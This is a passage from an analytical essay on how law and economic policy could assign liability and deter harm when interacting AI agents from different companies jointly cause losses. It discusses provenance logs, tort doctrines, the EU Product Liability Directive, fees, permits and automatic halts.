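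| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

A company investigating a harm that involves other companies' agents would usually have its own agent's full record but only the messages that the other agents sent it. This is, at best, the situation in the first row.

### Making records a requirement

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want deployers to record who contributed what throughout an agent's operation. They define the contribution of a party *p* as

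*κ* = probability of the harm as events unfolded − probability of the harm with *p*'s decisions neutralized

A party that could reasonably have foreseen the harm bears responsibility in proportion to *κ*, and a party that could not bears none. The remaining responsibility falls on institutions, such as standards bodies or regulators, that could have closed the gap but did not. Continuous records would also let someone intervene before the harm is complete, which may be the strongest reason to keep them.

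But *κ* is a but-for test expressed as a probability, so it has the same weakness. When five factories dump, *κ* is zero for each, and the institutions bear all the responsibility. When only four dump, *κ* is 1 for each, and the factories have equal responsibility, but the formula does not determine how much of the total falls on the institutions. Hu and colleagues admit that nobody can observe *κ* directly and that investigators would have to estimate it from logs and reruns. They also call provenance the "only viable basis" for making responsibility computable, which is too strong, since a regulator can compute an ambient tax without provenance.

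### A claimed proof that accountability is impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim that beyond a certain level of AI autonomy, no record or audit can make accountability work. Their theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence each other, and it rests on four conditions:

- Agents are responsible for an outcome only if they affected it.
- An agent's share of responsibility is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given what the agent knew and did.
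- At least one agent has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to one.

They measure autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1 by how far an AI agent acts outside human approval and on beliefs its supervisor does not share. If the least autonomous AI agent in a loop scores Λ, they argue, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of *n* agents, the shares can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than one when

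Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three agents, the threshold is about 0.67. At an autonomy of 0.7, each agent can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so 10% is left unassigned.

Many of the harms at issue here fall outside the theorem, which requires a person in the loop and assumes that feedback dies down and settles into an equilibrium. The flash crash met neither condition, because the selling program and the trading algorithms reacted to each other directly, and the feedback kept growing until the exchange paused trading. The theorem might apply where employees keep adjusting their companies' agents in response to what the other agents do.

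Even there, the limit on each agent's share is hard to accept. A driver who takes a corner too fast, with a 5% chance of a crash, could bear at most 5% of the responsibility for crashing. Nobody would bear the other 95%, even though the example involves no AI and no loop. The proof outline also treats having little information about an outcome as if the outcome were improbable. If a service fails on 95% of days, anyone can predict a failure while knowing nothing about the agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they describe this as a check of the model's consistency, not as evidence about real systems.

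A regulator can reject the conditions. An ambient tax and a charge for marginal contributions can both deter harm even though the payments do not add up to the loss.

### What records leave open, and what they cost

Suppose agent A publishes a wrong price, agent B trades on it, and a loss of $10,000 follows that neither would have caused alone. An investigator has every message and can rerun events perfectly. Under the but-for test, both agents caused the whole loss, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value assigns $5,000 to each. Under Who&When's definition, the error that counts is the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure, which is A's. Chen and colleagues would instead pick B if checking the price was B's job. Burgess argues that an agent is responsible for what it chooses to accept, which also points to B. Better records would not settle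 this disagreement, because the facts are not in dispute. Only a rule or a contract can settle it, preferably one made before the loss.

Better records, where they help, can also expose confidential information. An agent's inputs often include customers' messages, and its instructions may reveal how a company sets prices or chooses suppliers. Deleting the inputs would protect both, but when Chen and colleagues removed them, their method's accuracy in finding the decisive step fell from 30% to 19%. Competitors who shared full logs could also coordinate prices more easily. A neutral party could hold the logs and open them only after a harm, though somebody would have to pay for this and trust that party to keep the logs secure.

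Deployers may also prefer to keep poor records. Suppose five deployers each run one agent, and outages cost customers $100,000. One agent caused $60,000 of the loss and the other four caused $10,000 each. If the platform charges each deployer for its agent's share when the logs are complete, but splits the loss equally when they are not, the first agent's deployer pays $20,000 instead of $60,000 if its log is missing.

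Hu and colleagues would judge each party by what a reasonably informed company in its position should have foreseen, so that no party can avoid responsibility by keeping too few records. The platform could go further and charge the deployer without a log for any harm that the other logs do not account for. The worst offender would then owe $60,000 with or without its log. But this works only if the harm is additive and just one log is missing. If two deployers have no logs, the careful one may pay for harm that the careless one caused. The rule could also penalize a small company that lost its records by accident. Whether a court could treat a missing log this way depends on who has to prove what.

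## How does the law divide liability when causes cannot be separated?

Someone who sues for damages normally has to prove that the defendant caused the loss. If courts always required this proof, each of the five deployers could avoid liability by blaming the other four. American courts have therefore relaxed the requirement for some harms with several possible causes. Most of these doctrines still apply only to defendants who did something wrong, so they fit a company that skipped its tests better than a group of agents whose actions were harmless alone.

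### Two hunters and one pellet

The leading case on unidentified wrongdoers is the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions in November 1945. When a bird rose, both companions fired in his direction from 75 yards away, although they knew where he was. One pellet lodged in his eye and another in his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, but nobody could tell which of the two guns had fired that pellet.

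The court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters. Each had to show he had not caused the injury, and since neither could, each was liable for the whole loss. The court left them to divide the damages between themselves. It reasoned that both had been careless, and that if one could escape liability for lack of proof, so could the other, and Summers would recover nothing.

This rule, known as alternative liability, requires the victim to prove that every defendant was careless and that one of them caused the harm. It would suit a case in which one of two agents deleted a customer's files, both deployers had ignored warnings, and no log shows which agent did it. It does not apply to the two driving agents that blocked an ambulance, because their deployers may not have been careless and neither agent would have blocked the road alone.

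### A drug with 200 makers

The Supreme Court of California faced a harder problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriages, and Sindell later developed a malignant tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula. So many years had passed that neither she nor the companies could identify the maker of her mother's pills. The hunters' rule did not fit, because only five companies were before the court and the responsible one might not be among them.

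Sindell also argued that the companies had acted in concert, because they relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing. The court replied that imitation is common in industry and does not amount to a shared plan to do wrong. By the same reasoning, five companies that deploy the same model with the same settings are not acting in concert.

She also argued that all the makers were responsible for their industry's safety standard. A federal court had accepted this argument in a case against six makers of blasting caps, who had left some of their safety work to a trade association. The California court thought 200 companies were too many for such a rule, and noted that the government had largely set the safety standard for drugs. A handful of AI deployers with a joint safety committee would be more like the blasting-cap makers. The risk of shared liability might therefore make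 them hesitate to form a committee, even though coordination often prevents joint harms.

By four votes to three, the court adopted a new rule, market-share liability. A victim can sue if the defendants together sold a substantial share of the product that might have caused the injury. Each defendant then pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves it could not have made the product that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

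The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. The majority's answer works only when there are many victims. A company with 20% of the market pays 20% of each victim's damages, so its total payments roughly equal the harm its own product caused.

The victim still has to prove that the product caused the injury, and either that it was defective or that the defendants were at fault for selling it. Copies of one AI model may be as interchangeable as the pills were. But when a harm comes from a combination of agents, no single unidentified maker caused it, so market shares cannot estimate the probability that a given maker did.

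Market-share liability also deters poorly. If each of five deployers handles a fifth of the traffic and one of them prevents $1,000 of harm, its share of the traffic stays the same, so it saves only $200, as it would under an equal split. Shavell showed in *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985) that parties take the right amount of care if each pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. A deployer's share of the traffic equals that probability only if all the agents are equally risky.

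### Joint and several liability

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from one wrongdoer, which can then demand contribution, or reimbursement from the others for their shares. According to *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, the classic reason for the rule is to deter wrongdoing when the harm is indivisible. Another reason is that each wrongdoer in effect insures the victim against the others' bankruptcy.

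The victim has to prove that each defendant committed a wrong that contributed to the harm, but not how much it contributed. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, has a test for whether a harm is divisible. According to Schachtman Law, courts applying the test should divide the damages if the harms are distinct, or if there is a reasonable basis for working out how much of a single harm each cause produced.

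In 2009 the US Supreme Court decided how strong a basis courts need for dividing liability under the federal hazardous waste law. The case, *Burlington Northern* (opinion reproduced by FindLaw), concerned a farm-chemical distributor in Arvin, California, that spilled pesticides for 28 years, partly on land it leased from two railways. By 1989 the company was insolvent, and by 1998 the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million on the site.

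The trial court made the railways pay 9% of the governments' costs. Their land covered 19% of the site, the distributor had leased it for about 45% of its time in business, and the two chemicals that mattered on that land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. Multiplying these figures gives about 6%, which the court raised to 9% to allow for error. An appeals court found this evidence insufficient and held the railways liable for the entire cost, but the Supreme Court restored the 9% share.

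The law firm Goodwin, in *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), called the decision a "stark shift" away from joint and several liability, because a reasoned estimate was now enough to divide liability. The railways owed only about $720,000 of the first $8 million, and the governments had to bear the insolvent distributor's part, called the orphan share.

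The hazardous-waste law imposes strict liability, under which a defendant has to pay even if it took every precaution. The governments had to prove only that the railways owned part of the site. This approach can make parties liable even if their conduct alone was harmless. A legislature could write a similar law for AI agents, making everyone with an agent on a platform fully liable for outages unless they could show a basis for dividing the harm. Deployers would have a strong reason to keep good logs, since a company without them might owe the whole bill. But when agents interact, even complete logs may not provide a basis for dividing the harm.

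Such a law would also have to name the makers of AI models to cover them. Shell sold one of the pesticides and knew that distributors spilled it, but it paid nothing because the Supreme Court read the statute as covering sellers only if they intended some of the product to become waste.

### What a negligence rule does to caution

Suppose a court requires two units of caution from each of the five deployers. A deployer that complies owes nothing, and those that don't are jointly liable for the whole loss. If four comply and the fifth takes no caution, the harm is $84,000. The fifth saved $2,000 on caution and owes the full amount of the harm.

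Taking care is the better choice even when others are careless. If all five are careless and split the damages equally, each pays $20,000. If some take care, the careless ones each pay even more. Taking care costs only $2,000, so all five do it and nobody pays damages. They don't have to trust one another, whereas under a group fine they would. The court also never collects more than the cost of the harm, whereas an ambient tax may.

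The careless company could argue that $80,000 of the harm would have happened anyway. If the court agrees and holds the company liable for only the other $4,000, the company still loses twice what it saved.

Holmström's theorem does not rule out this result, because the court observes how cautious each deployer was and can raise one company's payment without changing the other four. The payments could even compensate the customers in full. Each deployer would pay $16,000 and the careless company another $4,000, for a total equal to the $84,000 of harm.

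Courts can't always tell whether a party was careful. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, argues that traditional negligence rules give all parties efficient incentives only under unrealistically ideal conditions. Suppose a court detects a careless deployer one time in ten. If the deployer is liable for the whole loss, carelessness costs it $8,400 on average, which is still enough to deter it. If it is liable only for the extra $4,000, carelessness costs it $400 on average, less than it saves by being careless.

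Liability for the whole loss therefore strongly deters carelessness even when evidence is poor, but careful companies pay heavily when courts wrongly find them careless. If a court makes that mistake about each careful deployer 5% of the time, independently of the others, each pays about $3,600 on average, almost twice what it spends on caution. Friedman would instead divide liability according to how much each party's actions raised the chance of an accident. The court would not have to judge blame, but it would still have to learn what each party did.

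The court can also require the wrong amount of care. *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) analyses this problem for negligence rules. Because the liability is so large, the five deployers would all comply even with a mistaken standard. If the court required either one unit of care or three, the total cost to society would be $92,500 instead of $90,000.

*Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) argued that courts can refuse contribution without weakening deterrence. If customers always sue the richest careless deployer, and it cannot recover anything from the others, the richest company will take care. Customers cannot win against a careful company, so they would sue the second richest, which will then take care too, and so on down to the poorest.

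This reasoning fails under strict liability. The richest company would pay the whole loss however careful it was, so it would take two units of caution and the other four would take none. If the law allowed contribution in equal shares, the companies would again split the loss equally and take 0.4 units each. A discussion on the legal website Justia notes that strict liability could work if each party had to pay 100% of the damages, instead of all parties together paying that amount. Such a rule would be an ambient tax imposed through a lawsuit.

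Negligence rules also have drawbacks. If deployers are careful, the customers bear the $80,000 of losses, and a company whose agent does more harm than its business is worth can stay open. The rule also does nothing in the ambulance case unless a court decides that a careful deployer would have tested its agent with agents trained elsewhere. Whether it is fair to require that depends on how foreseeable it was that the agents would meet.

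### Deployers that cannot pay

A company with only $1,500 to lose has no reason to spend $2,000 on caution. Joint liability for negligence does not help the customers if only this company is careless, because the four careful deployers owe nothing and the customers recover $1,500 of their $84,000 loss.

Under strict liability, the effect of joint liability depends on how much money the other deployers have. Under several liability, the alternative, each defendant pays only its own share. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 2000) concludes that neither rule is always better, and that which one deters more depends on the defendants' solvency.

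| Assets of each of the other four | Rule | Caution of each of the four | Harm | Customers' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Several | 0.4 | $96,800 | $19,360 |
| $30,000 | Joint and several | 0.5 | $96,000 | $0 |
| $20,000 | Several | 0.4 | $96,800 | $19,360 |
| $20,000 | Joint and several | 0 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

If the four remaining companies have $30,000 each, they can cover the bankrupt one's share. Each company pays a quarter of the harm instead of a fifth, so it takes slightly more care, and the customers recover everything. If each has only $20,000, a quarter of the harm is more than it owns. The companies will go bankrupt whether they are careful or not, so they stop taking care, and the customers end up worse off than under several liability.

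A large company can deliberately put itself in the same position by running its agent through a subsidiary with almost no money. A court could hold the parent company liable, or a platform could demand a deposit. To deter carelessness under a negligence rule, the deposit has to be just over $2,000 if courts always detect carelessness, and over $20,000 if they detect it one time in ten. To compensate the customers, the deposit would have to cover the whole loss.

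Insurance can fund compensation. Justice Roger Traynor argued in 1944, in a passage that the *Sindell* majority quotes, that a manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and spread the cost among the public. But a deployer that pays the same premium however it behaves gains nothing from caution. The insurer therefore has to observe how careful the deployer is, or it faces the problem of hidden action itself. Unlike a court, it can demand access to logs and test results before it sells the policy.

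A single insurer covering every deployer on a platform would have an even better incentive. Under strict liability it would pay for all the outages, so each unit of caution by any deployer would save it $2,000. It would want all five to take two units, and could require this in the policy. But insurers rely on most customers not making claims at once, and agents running on the same model may fail together. A shared fault could bring thirty claims in the same week.

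### The law on AI agents in December 2026

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites AI that coaxed children into self-harm or suicide as an example of the danger. Such cases usually involve one product from one company.

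AB 316 removes one defense but does not divide liability among defendants. It is less useful against a joint harm, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. Each of the five deployers could argue that the outage would have happened without its agent, that nobody could have foreseen the interaction, or that the other four were more to blame.

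The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, goes further. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026, and it counts software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without any proof of carelessness, though the victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Several of its provisions bear on joint harms:

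- To decide whether a product is defective, a court has to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it. An agent that is harmless alone could therefore count as defective because of how it interacts with others.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them, which can then pursue the others under national law.
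- A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because someone else's action also contributed to the damage.
- If a defendant fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

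The presumption about evidence partly covers missing logs. A company that hides its log risks losing the case. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never kept a log has nothing to hand over. The defendant can also rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive would not help most customers of the five deployers. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a business that loses sales in an outage gets nothing. It also excludes property used exclusively for work and data used professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also notes that the directive does not cover lost money, and contrasts it with JPMorgan's practice of leaving an AI agent's losses with the customer.

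Liability also falls on manufacturers, including companies that sell an agent under their own brand, but not on every deployer, so a company that only rents an agent may not be liable. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may often be true when many agents interact in a new way.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove causation in fault-based lawsuits, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has taken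 the same view, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but a fine does not compensate a victim. The Product Liability Directive also leaves a gap for agents that cause harm during testing, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development.

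### Proposals for agents of different companies

Srinivasan argues in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that current law assumes a single agent. In her example, an agent built by company X hands a task to an agent built by Y, which calls on one built by Z, and the harm comes from their interaction. Product law has rules for faulty components, but they assume that a manufacturer chose the components beforehand. Here one agent chooses another while working, and no human approves the combination.

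The Product Liability Directive could lead to the same dispute. It makes a manufacturer liable for a component that it integrated or that someone else integrated with its consent. A court would have to decide whether selling an agent that can hire other agents counts as consent to each one it hires.

Srinivasan adds that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies can no longer argue that the AI acted autonomously. That reading seems too pessimistic, because the law covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. But X can still blame Y's agent, and Y can blame Z's.

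Srinivasan proposes that legislators, besides requiring logs and identities for agents, choose a rule for dividing liability. The options are joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. The presumption gives the victim an obvious company to sue. That company also has some control, because it can limit which agents its own agent may hire and require the makers of those agents to reimburse it. But the presumption does not help in the case of the five deployers, because their agents meet on a platform with no coordinating agent.

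*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from three Harvard researchers to classify AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals. Low-risk systems with an owner are like ordinary dogs, and the owner pays for the damage. High-risk systems that nobody controls are like wolves, which people tried to eliminate. The scheme usefully separates harms that too many parties could be made to pay for from harms that nobody could. But it rates each system by its own risk, so it would class two driving agents as safe if each is safe alone, even if they are dangerous together.

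### Making the group itself liable

If no member of a group can fairly bear the blame, the law could hold the group itself responsible. The philosopher Christian List discusses this idea in an interview (Franklin and Rachman, 2026, in *Q&A*). Corporate liability already fills what he calls responsibility gaps. A court can make a corporation pay compensation even when no employee, manager or director is individually liable.

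List counts a group as an agent only if it can represent its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public space fails this test, even though it may behave in ways that no individual intended. The trading programs in the flash crash probably failed it too, because the programs had individual goals but no shared one, and nothing in the group could have decided to stop.

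A swarm in which one agent plans and thousands of others carry out its instructions comes much closer to meeting List's conditions. But such a swarm usually has one owner, and the law can already make the owner pay, so there is less need to hold the swarm itself liable. The agents of competing companies have no single owner who is liable for them all, but they are much more likely to be a crowd that doesn't meet the conditions.

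*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests, in its comparison with firms, that the law could supply the missing structure. For example, a legislature could require the five deployers to form an association that pays for all outages on their platform. If the association charged each company an equal share, the equal split would return, and each company would again take 0.4 units of caution.

The association would need the power to inspect its members' logs and to charge or expel careless members. It would then require two units of caution from each member, the level that minimizes their total spending on caution and damages. Making the group liable therefore means that the group, rather than the court, has to check how careful each member is. This is an improvement if members will show each other, or a neutral manager, records that they would fight to keep out of court. Competitors may refuse to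 share these records, and careful members may resent paying for the rest.

The other difficulty is that a court can strip a corporation of its assets, but, as List points out, it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system. Franklin mentions that Argentina's government is considering making AI-run corporations legal entities. Such a corporation could own money and lose it in court, but it could also become another thinly funded company that protects the people who profit from the agent.

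Deposits would give an association assets from the start, as long as members could not withdraw them before customers had time to file claims. A platform could require deployers to join the association before giving their agents access. But no one controls access to the open internet, so a deployer that refuses to join can keep running its agent there.

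## When is it better to regulate what agents do than to penalize the result?

Regulators who want less farm pollution usually act on what an inspector can see on the farm. They seldom rely on measuring pollution in the river and charging everyone upstream. Horan, Claassen and Cooper (2000), in *Environmental Risk and Agri-Environmental Policy Design*, note that governments in some American states and in Europe have taxed or rationed fertilizer, and that taking cropland out of production is a major part of US policy.

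A platform that hosts AI agents can count each agent's requests and measure its order volume without knowing who caused a harm. It can also ask the deployer whether it tested the agent with other companies' agents before release, and which model the agent runs on. A rule about any of these avoids having to divide responsibility for the harm afterwards. But whoever writes the rule has to judge in advance how these factors relate to the harm, and a mistake can make the rule useless or harmful.

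### What a uniform rule costs

The simplest rule requires the same level of caution from every company. That works perfectly in the five-deployer example because all five companies have the same costs. Suppose caution costs three of them *a*²/2, as before, but costs the other two 2*a*², perhaps because their agents do urgent work that is hard to slow down. The table gives harm and costs in thousands of dollars.

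| Rule | Caution of the three | Caution of the two | Harm | Cost of caution | Saving over no caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units each | 2 | 2 | 80 | 22 | −2 |
| Best uniform rule | 0.91 | 0.91 | 90.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Best mix | 2 | 0.5 | 86 | 7 | 7 |

A rule of 2 units each is now worse than no rule, although it produces the lowest harm in the table. The best uniform rule achieves less than two-thirds of the possible saving, and the regulator has to know how many deployers have high costs to find it.

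An ambient tax of $1 per dollar of harm leads to the best mix of caution, even though the regulator never learns which deployers can add caution at lower cost. Each deployer adds caution until another unit would cost it more than $2,000, which happens at 2 units for three of them and at half a unit for the others.

A fee can do the same if it is charged on something closely tied to the harm. Suppose a unit of caution means sending 1,000 fewer requests, and every 1,000 requests do $2,000 of harm. A fee of $2,000 per 1,000 requests gives deployers the same incentives as the ambient tax, and no deployer pays for what another did. A uniform fee therefore works much better than a uniform limit when costs differ between deployers.

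A single fee works poorly when requests differ in how much harm they do. If costs are equal again, but a thousand fewer requests would prevent $3,000 of harm from each of three agents and only $500 from each of the other two, separate fees would save $13,750 in total. The best single fee is still $2,000, but it would save only $10,000 because it is too low for the three more dangerous agents and too high for the other two.

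Horan and colleagues compared such taxes in 1,000 simulated watersheds, each with four groups of farms. Taxes tailored to each group always produced greater net benefits than a uniform fertilizer tax. The tailored scheme also subsidized land, because the same amount of fertilizer causes less runoff when spread over more land. Similarly, a platform that charges only per request may get fewer requests that each take more computing time, so it might have to charge for that time too.

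When Horan and colleagues calculated the fertilizer tax from average weather, ignoring random variation, it came out 30% to 37% too low on average. This reduced net benefits by at most 8%, but it made extreme pollution three or four times as likely. A platform that set its request fee from average traffic could make the same mistake, because outages tend to happen when traffic peaks.

### Fees for AI agents

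Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents for adding data to a shared database that other agents search. An agent that fills the database with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The fee would rise with a new entry's similarity to existing ones, so text that is 95% redundant would cost a lot to add, while new, verifiable information would cost little.

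This is a Pigouvian tax on each contribution, and it works because the database can check each entry when it arrives. But similarity is only a proxy for harm. An agent could reword its copies until they looked new, and a false entry may resemble nothing else in the database. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each setting would need its own measure of value.

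One proposal is a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on the economist James Tobin's proposed tax on financial transactions. It would discourage agents from sending thousands of messages just because each one costs almost nothing. But the tax would be the same for a message that checks a price as for one that helps crash a market, so it is better suited to harms caused by the volume of messages than to harms caused by how agents interact.

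Companies respond differently depending on what is taxed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that taxing data centres' electricity encourages companies to use less of it, while taxing their reserved capacity encourages steadier demand. Ohio makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. A platform whose outages come from sudden surges in requests might likewise sell request capacity in advance and charge heavily for anything above it.

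Faivre and Cen add that a tax can pay for oversight, which regulators often struggle to fund. They doubt that taxes suit harms to rights, such as discrimination, and they list familiar dangers, such as companies moving to places without the tax. The risk of such moves is high for agents, since a deployer can switch to another platform in an afternoon.

### Permits that deployers can trade

A platform could fix the total number of requests instead of setting a fee, and let deployers trade permits for them. In the example with unequal costs, the best mix requires 7 units of caution in total. If the platform hands out permits that oblige each company to cut back by 1.4 units, the two with high costs would pay up to $5,600 to avoid the last unit, while the other three could supply it for $1,400. At a price of $2,000 per unit, the three each sell 0.6 units' worth of permits and the two each buy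 0.9, which again produces the best mix.

If the price settles above the $2,000 of harm that a unit prevents, the platform has set the limit too tight.

Ordinary pollution permits fail when nobody can observe how much each company pollutes, because a company can exceed its allowance unnoticed. Ali, Le Grusse and Rio (2008), in *Tradable Permits Under Threat to Manage Nonpoint Source Pollution*, propose backing the permits with an ambient tax that applies if total pollution exceeds the limit. The regulator starts with a tax high enough to deter everyone. Once trading has revealed a permit price, the regulator resets the tax to that price and so never has to investigate anybody's costs.

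The idea is neat, but I doubt that it removes the need for individual measurement. In Ali and colleagues' model, the permits a farm uses determine how much it can produce. If a deployer could sell all its permits and operate as before, nobody would have a reason to buy any. Permits therefore have to cover something the platform can check and enforce, such as requests. With only five deployers, the market would also be thin, and one large buyer could move the price. And if the platform allots permits based on past traffic, companies will inflate their traffic beforehand.

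### Halts and speed limits

Fees and permits work only if there is time to respond to a price, and in a feedback loop there may not be. Suppose a loop between trading agents has cost customers $1,000 and the loss doubles every minute. After ten minutes it exceeds $1 million. If an automatic halt stops the loop after five minutes, the loss is $32,000. Even if each halt costs other users $5,000 in lost business, halting is worthwhile as long as at least about one alarm in 200 is real.

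The evidence from financial markets is encouraging but thin. In the 2010 flash crash, prices steadied after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. This fits the account of a loop that needed constant trading to keep going, but a single case cannot prove that the pause ended the fall. Hammond and colleagues recommend similar pauses for AI agents, or an automatic return to earlier strategies when behaviour passes certain limits, but they report no measurements of how well pauses work.

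Tomašev and colleagues propose a gradual response. If transactions rose suddenly, or one group of agents took an unusual share of the computing power, the fastest agents would first face higher charges or lower rate limits. Only a serious alarm would stop all non-essential activity, which would resume once someone had worked out what happened.

Agents may learn to stay just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers to be hidden and changeable, like the checks in a financial audit. Secrecy makes sense for emergency halts but less sense for everyday limits, because a deployer can't plan to comply with a number it doesn't know. Combining a published limit on each agent's request rate with a secret trigger for the whole platform would probably work better than either alone.

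Other market rules change the conditions of trading instead of stopping it. Hammond and colleagues cite research suggesting that a smaller tick size, the minimum step by which a price can move, may reduce algorithms' incentive to collude. They also mention limiting how many agents interact at once, or charging more to take part when a system is crowded, as some cities do for roads.

### Tests with other agents, and too many copies of one model

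A speed limit or a request fee would not have helped the ambulance, because neither driving agent did anything to excess. Testing the two agents on the same road would have exposed the problem in minutes. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers mostly test their systems in isolation, and that companies may hesitate to test together because they would reveal commercial secrets. A government institute could host the joint tests.

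The number of pairs to test grows quickly, however, as agents are added. Five agents form 10 pairs, but fifty form 1,225, and each time a deployer updates one agent, 49 of those pairs need testing again. A platform could instead keep a few dozen typical agents and require every new agent to pass tests against them, but these tests would miss a loop that starts only when hundreds of agents are active.

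Voluntary testing can also put careful developers at a competitive disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks make an agent slower or more expensive, less careful rivals may drive it out of the market. They hope customers will pay extra for a certified agent. Where customers don't bear the joint harm themselves, I expect them to choose a cheaper, uncertified one, which is a reason to make the tests compulsory.

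No deployer can test for diversity of models, since it depends on what everyone else has chosen. Suppose thirty manufacturers each run a purchasing agent, each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month, and the loss is $1,000 times the square of the number of agents that fail together. If all thirty use the same model, the expected loss is $9,000 a month. If they are split evenly among three models that fail independently, it is about $3,100, although the average number of failing agents is the same.

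A regulator could cap the share of a market that runs on one model, or charge a fee that rises with that share. Both require companies to disclose which models their agents run on, and some companies would have to settle for a worse model. The benefit shrinks if different models share training data and so make the same mistakes. Hammond and colleagues suggest the milder measure of controlling whether the models in the most important systems update at the same time. If updates are staggered, a faulty update reaches only some of the agents before people notice.

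### Measuring smaller groups

A platform can also keep penalizing the result but measure it more finely. Suppose the five original deployers, all with equal costs, move to two servers, two on one and three on the other. The platform records each server's outages separately and splits each server's bill equally among the deployers that use it.

| How the platform measures outages | Caution of each deployer | Saving over no caution |
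|---|---|---|
| All five together | 0.4 | $3,600 |
| Groups of two and three | 1 in the pair, 0.67 in the trio | $6,300 |
| Each deployer separately | 2 | $10,000 |

A single division increases the saving by about three-quarters, and the payments still add up to exactly the harm. The division is worth making if running a second server adds less than about $2,700 in costs.

Smaller groups make an ambient tax fairer too. If one deployer takes no caution, four innocent companies each pay $4,000 in a group of five, but only one does in a pair. Dividing the group doesn't work if agents in one part harm those in another, as when one server's agents trade with the other's. Tomašev and colleagues would divide agent markets into compartments with monitored gateways between them, which would limit the spread of a failure and show where it began.

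### A tax that exists only as a threat

*Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) analyses a policy in which a regulator first lets polluters try to meet a target in their own way. If they fail, the regulator investigates their costs and imposes a permanent ambient tax, charged on all pollution above a cutoff. If they succeed, the regulator takes no action and the same threat stands for the next period.

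The cutoff cannot equal the target. If it did, a deployer could skip caution for a year, comply from then on and never pay anything. The threat works only if

cutoff ≤ target − *rC* ÷ *t*

where *r* is the interest rate, *t* the tax rate and *C* the yearly cost of efficient caution for the deployer that spends the most. In the example with unequal costs, the target is $86,000 and the highest spending is $2,000 a year. At an interest rate of 10%, the cutoff must be $85,800 or less. Once the tax applied, each company would then owe at least $200 a year indefinitely. That is worth $2,000 today, just enough to cancel what a company could save by skipping a year.

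This makes the best mix a stable outcome, but taking no caution at all is also stable. A deployer that expects the others to do nothing would have to spend $24,500 a year to meet the target alone, and would avoid a tax of only $200. The regulator could lower the cutoff to about $61,000, which would make one of the three cheaper deployers willing to take all the precautions itself. The total cost to society would then be $110,500, more than with no caution. Segerson and Wu prove that when costs differ, no cutoff that supports the best mix can rule out free riding.

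Their solution is to make the tax retroactive. If the deployers miss the target, they pay for the first period too. With this change, the cutoff can equal the target, and the efficient mix is the only stable outcome. For the deployers, this is the same as an ambient tax from the start, but the regulator avoids the cost of investigating them unless they miss the target. A platform could put such a charge in its terms of service so that deployers would know about it in advance.

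Segerson and Wu show that threatening to withdraw a subsidy works in the same way as threatening a tax, so a platform could offer all its deployers a discount and reduce it if outages exceeded the target. In Segerson and Wu's model, a threat can deter even a company that could never pay the full tax, provided it can afford the precautions.

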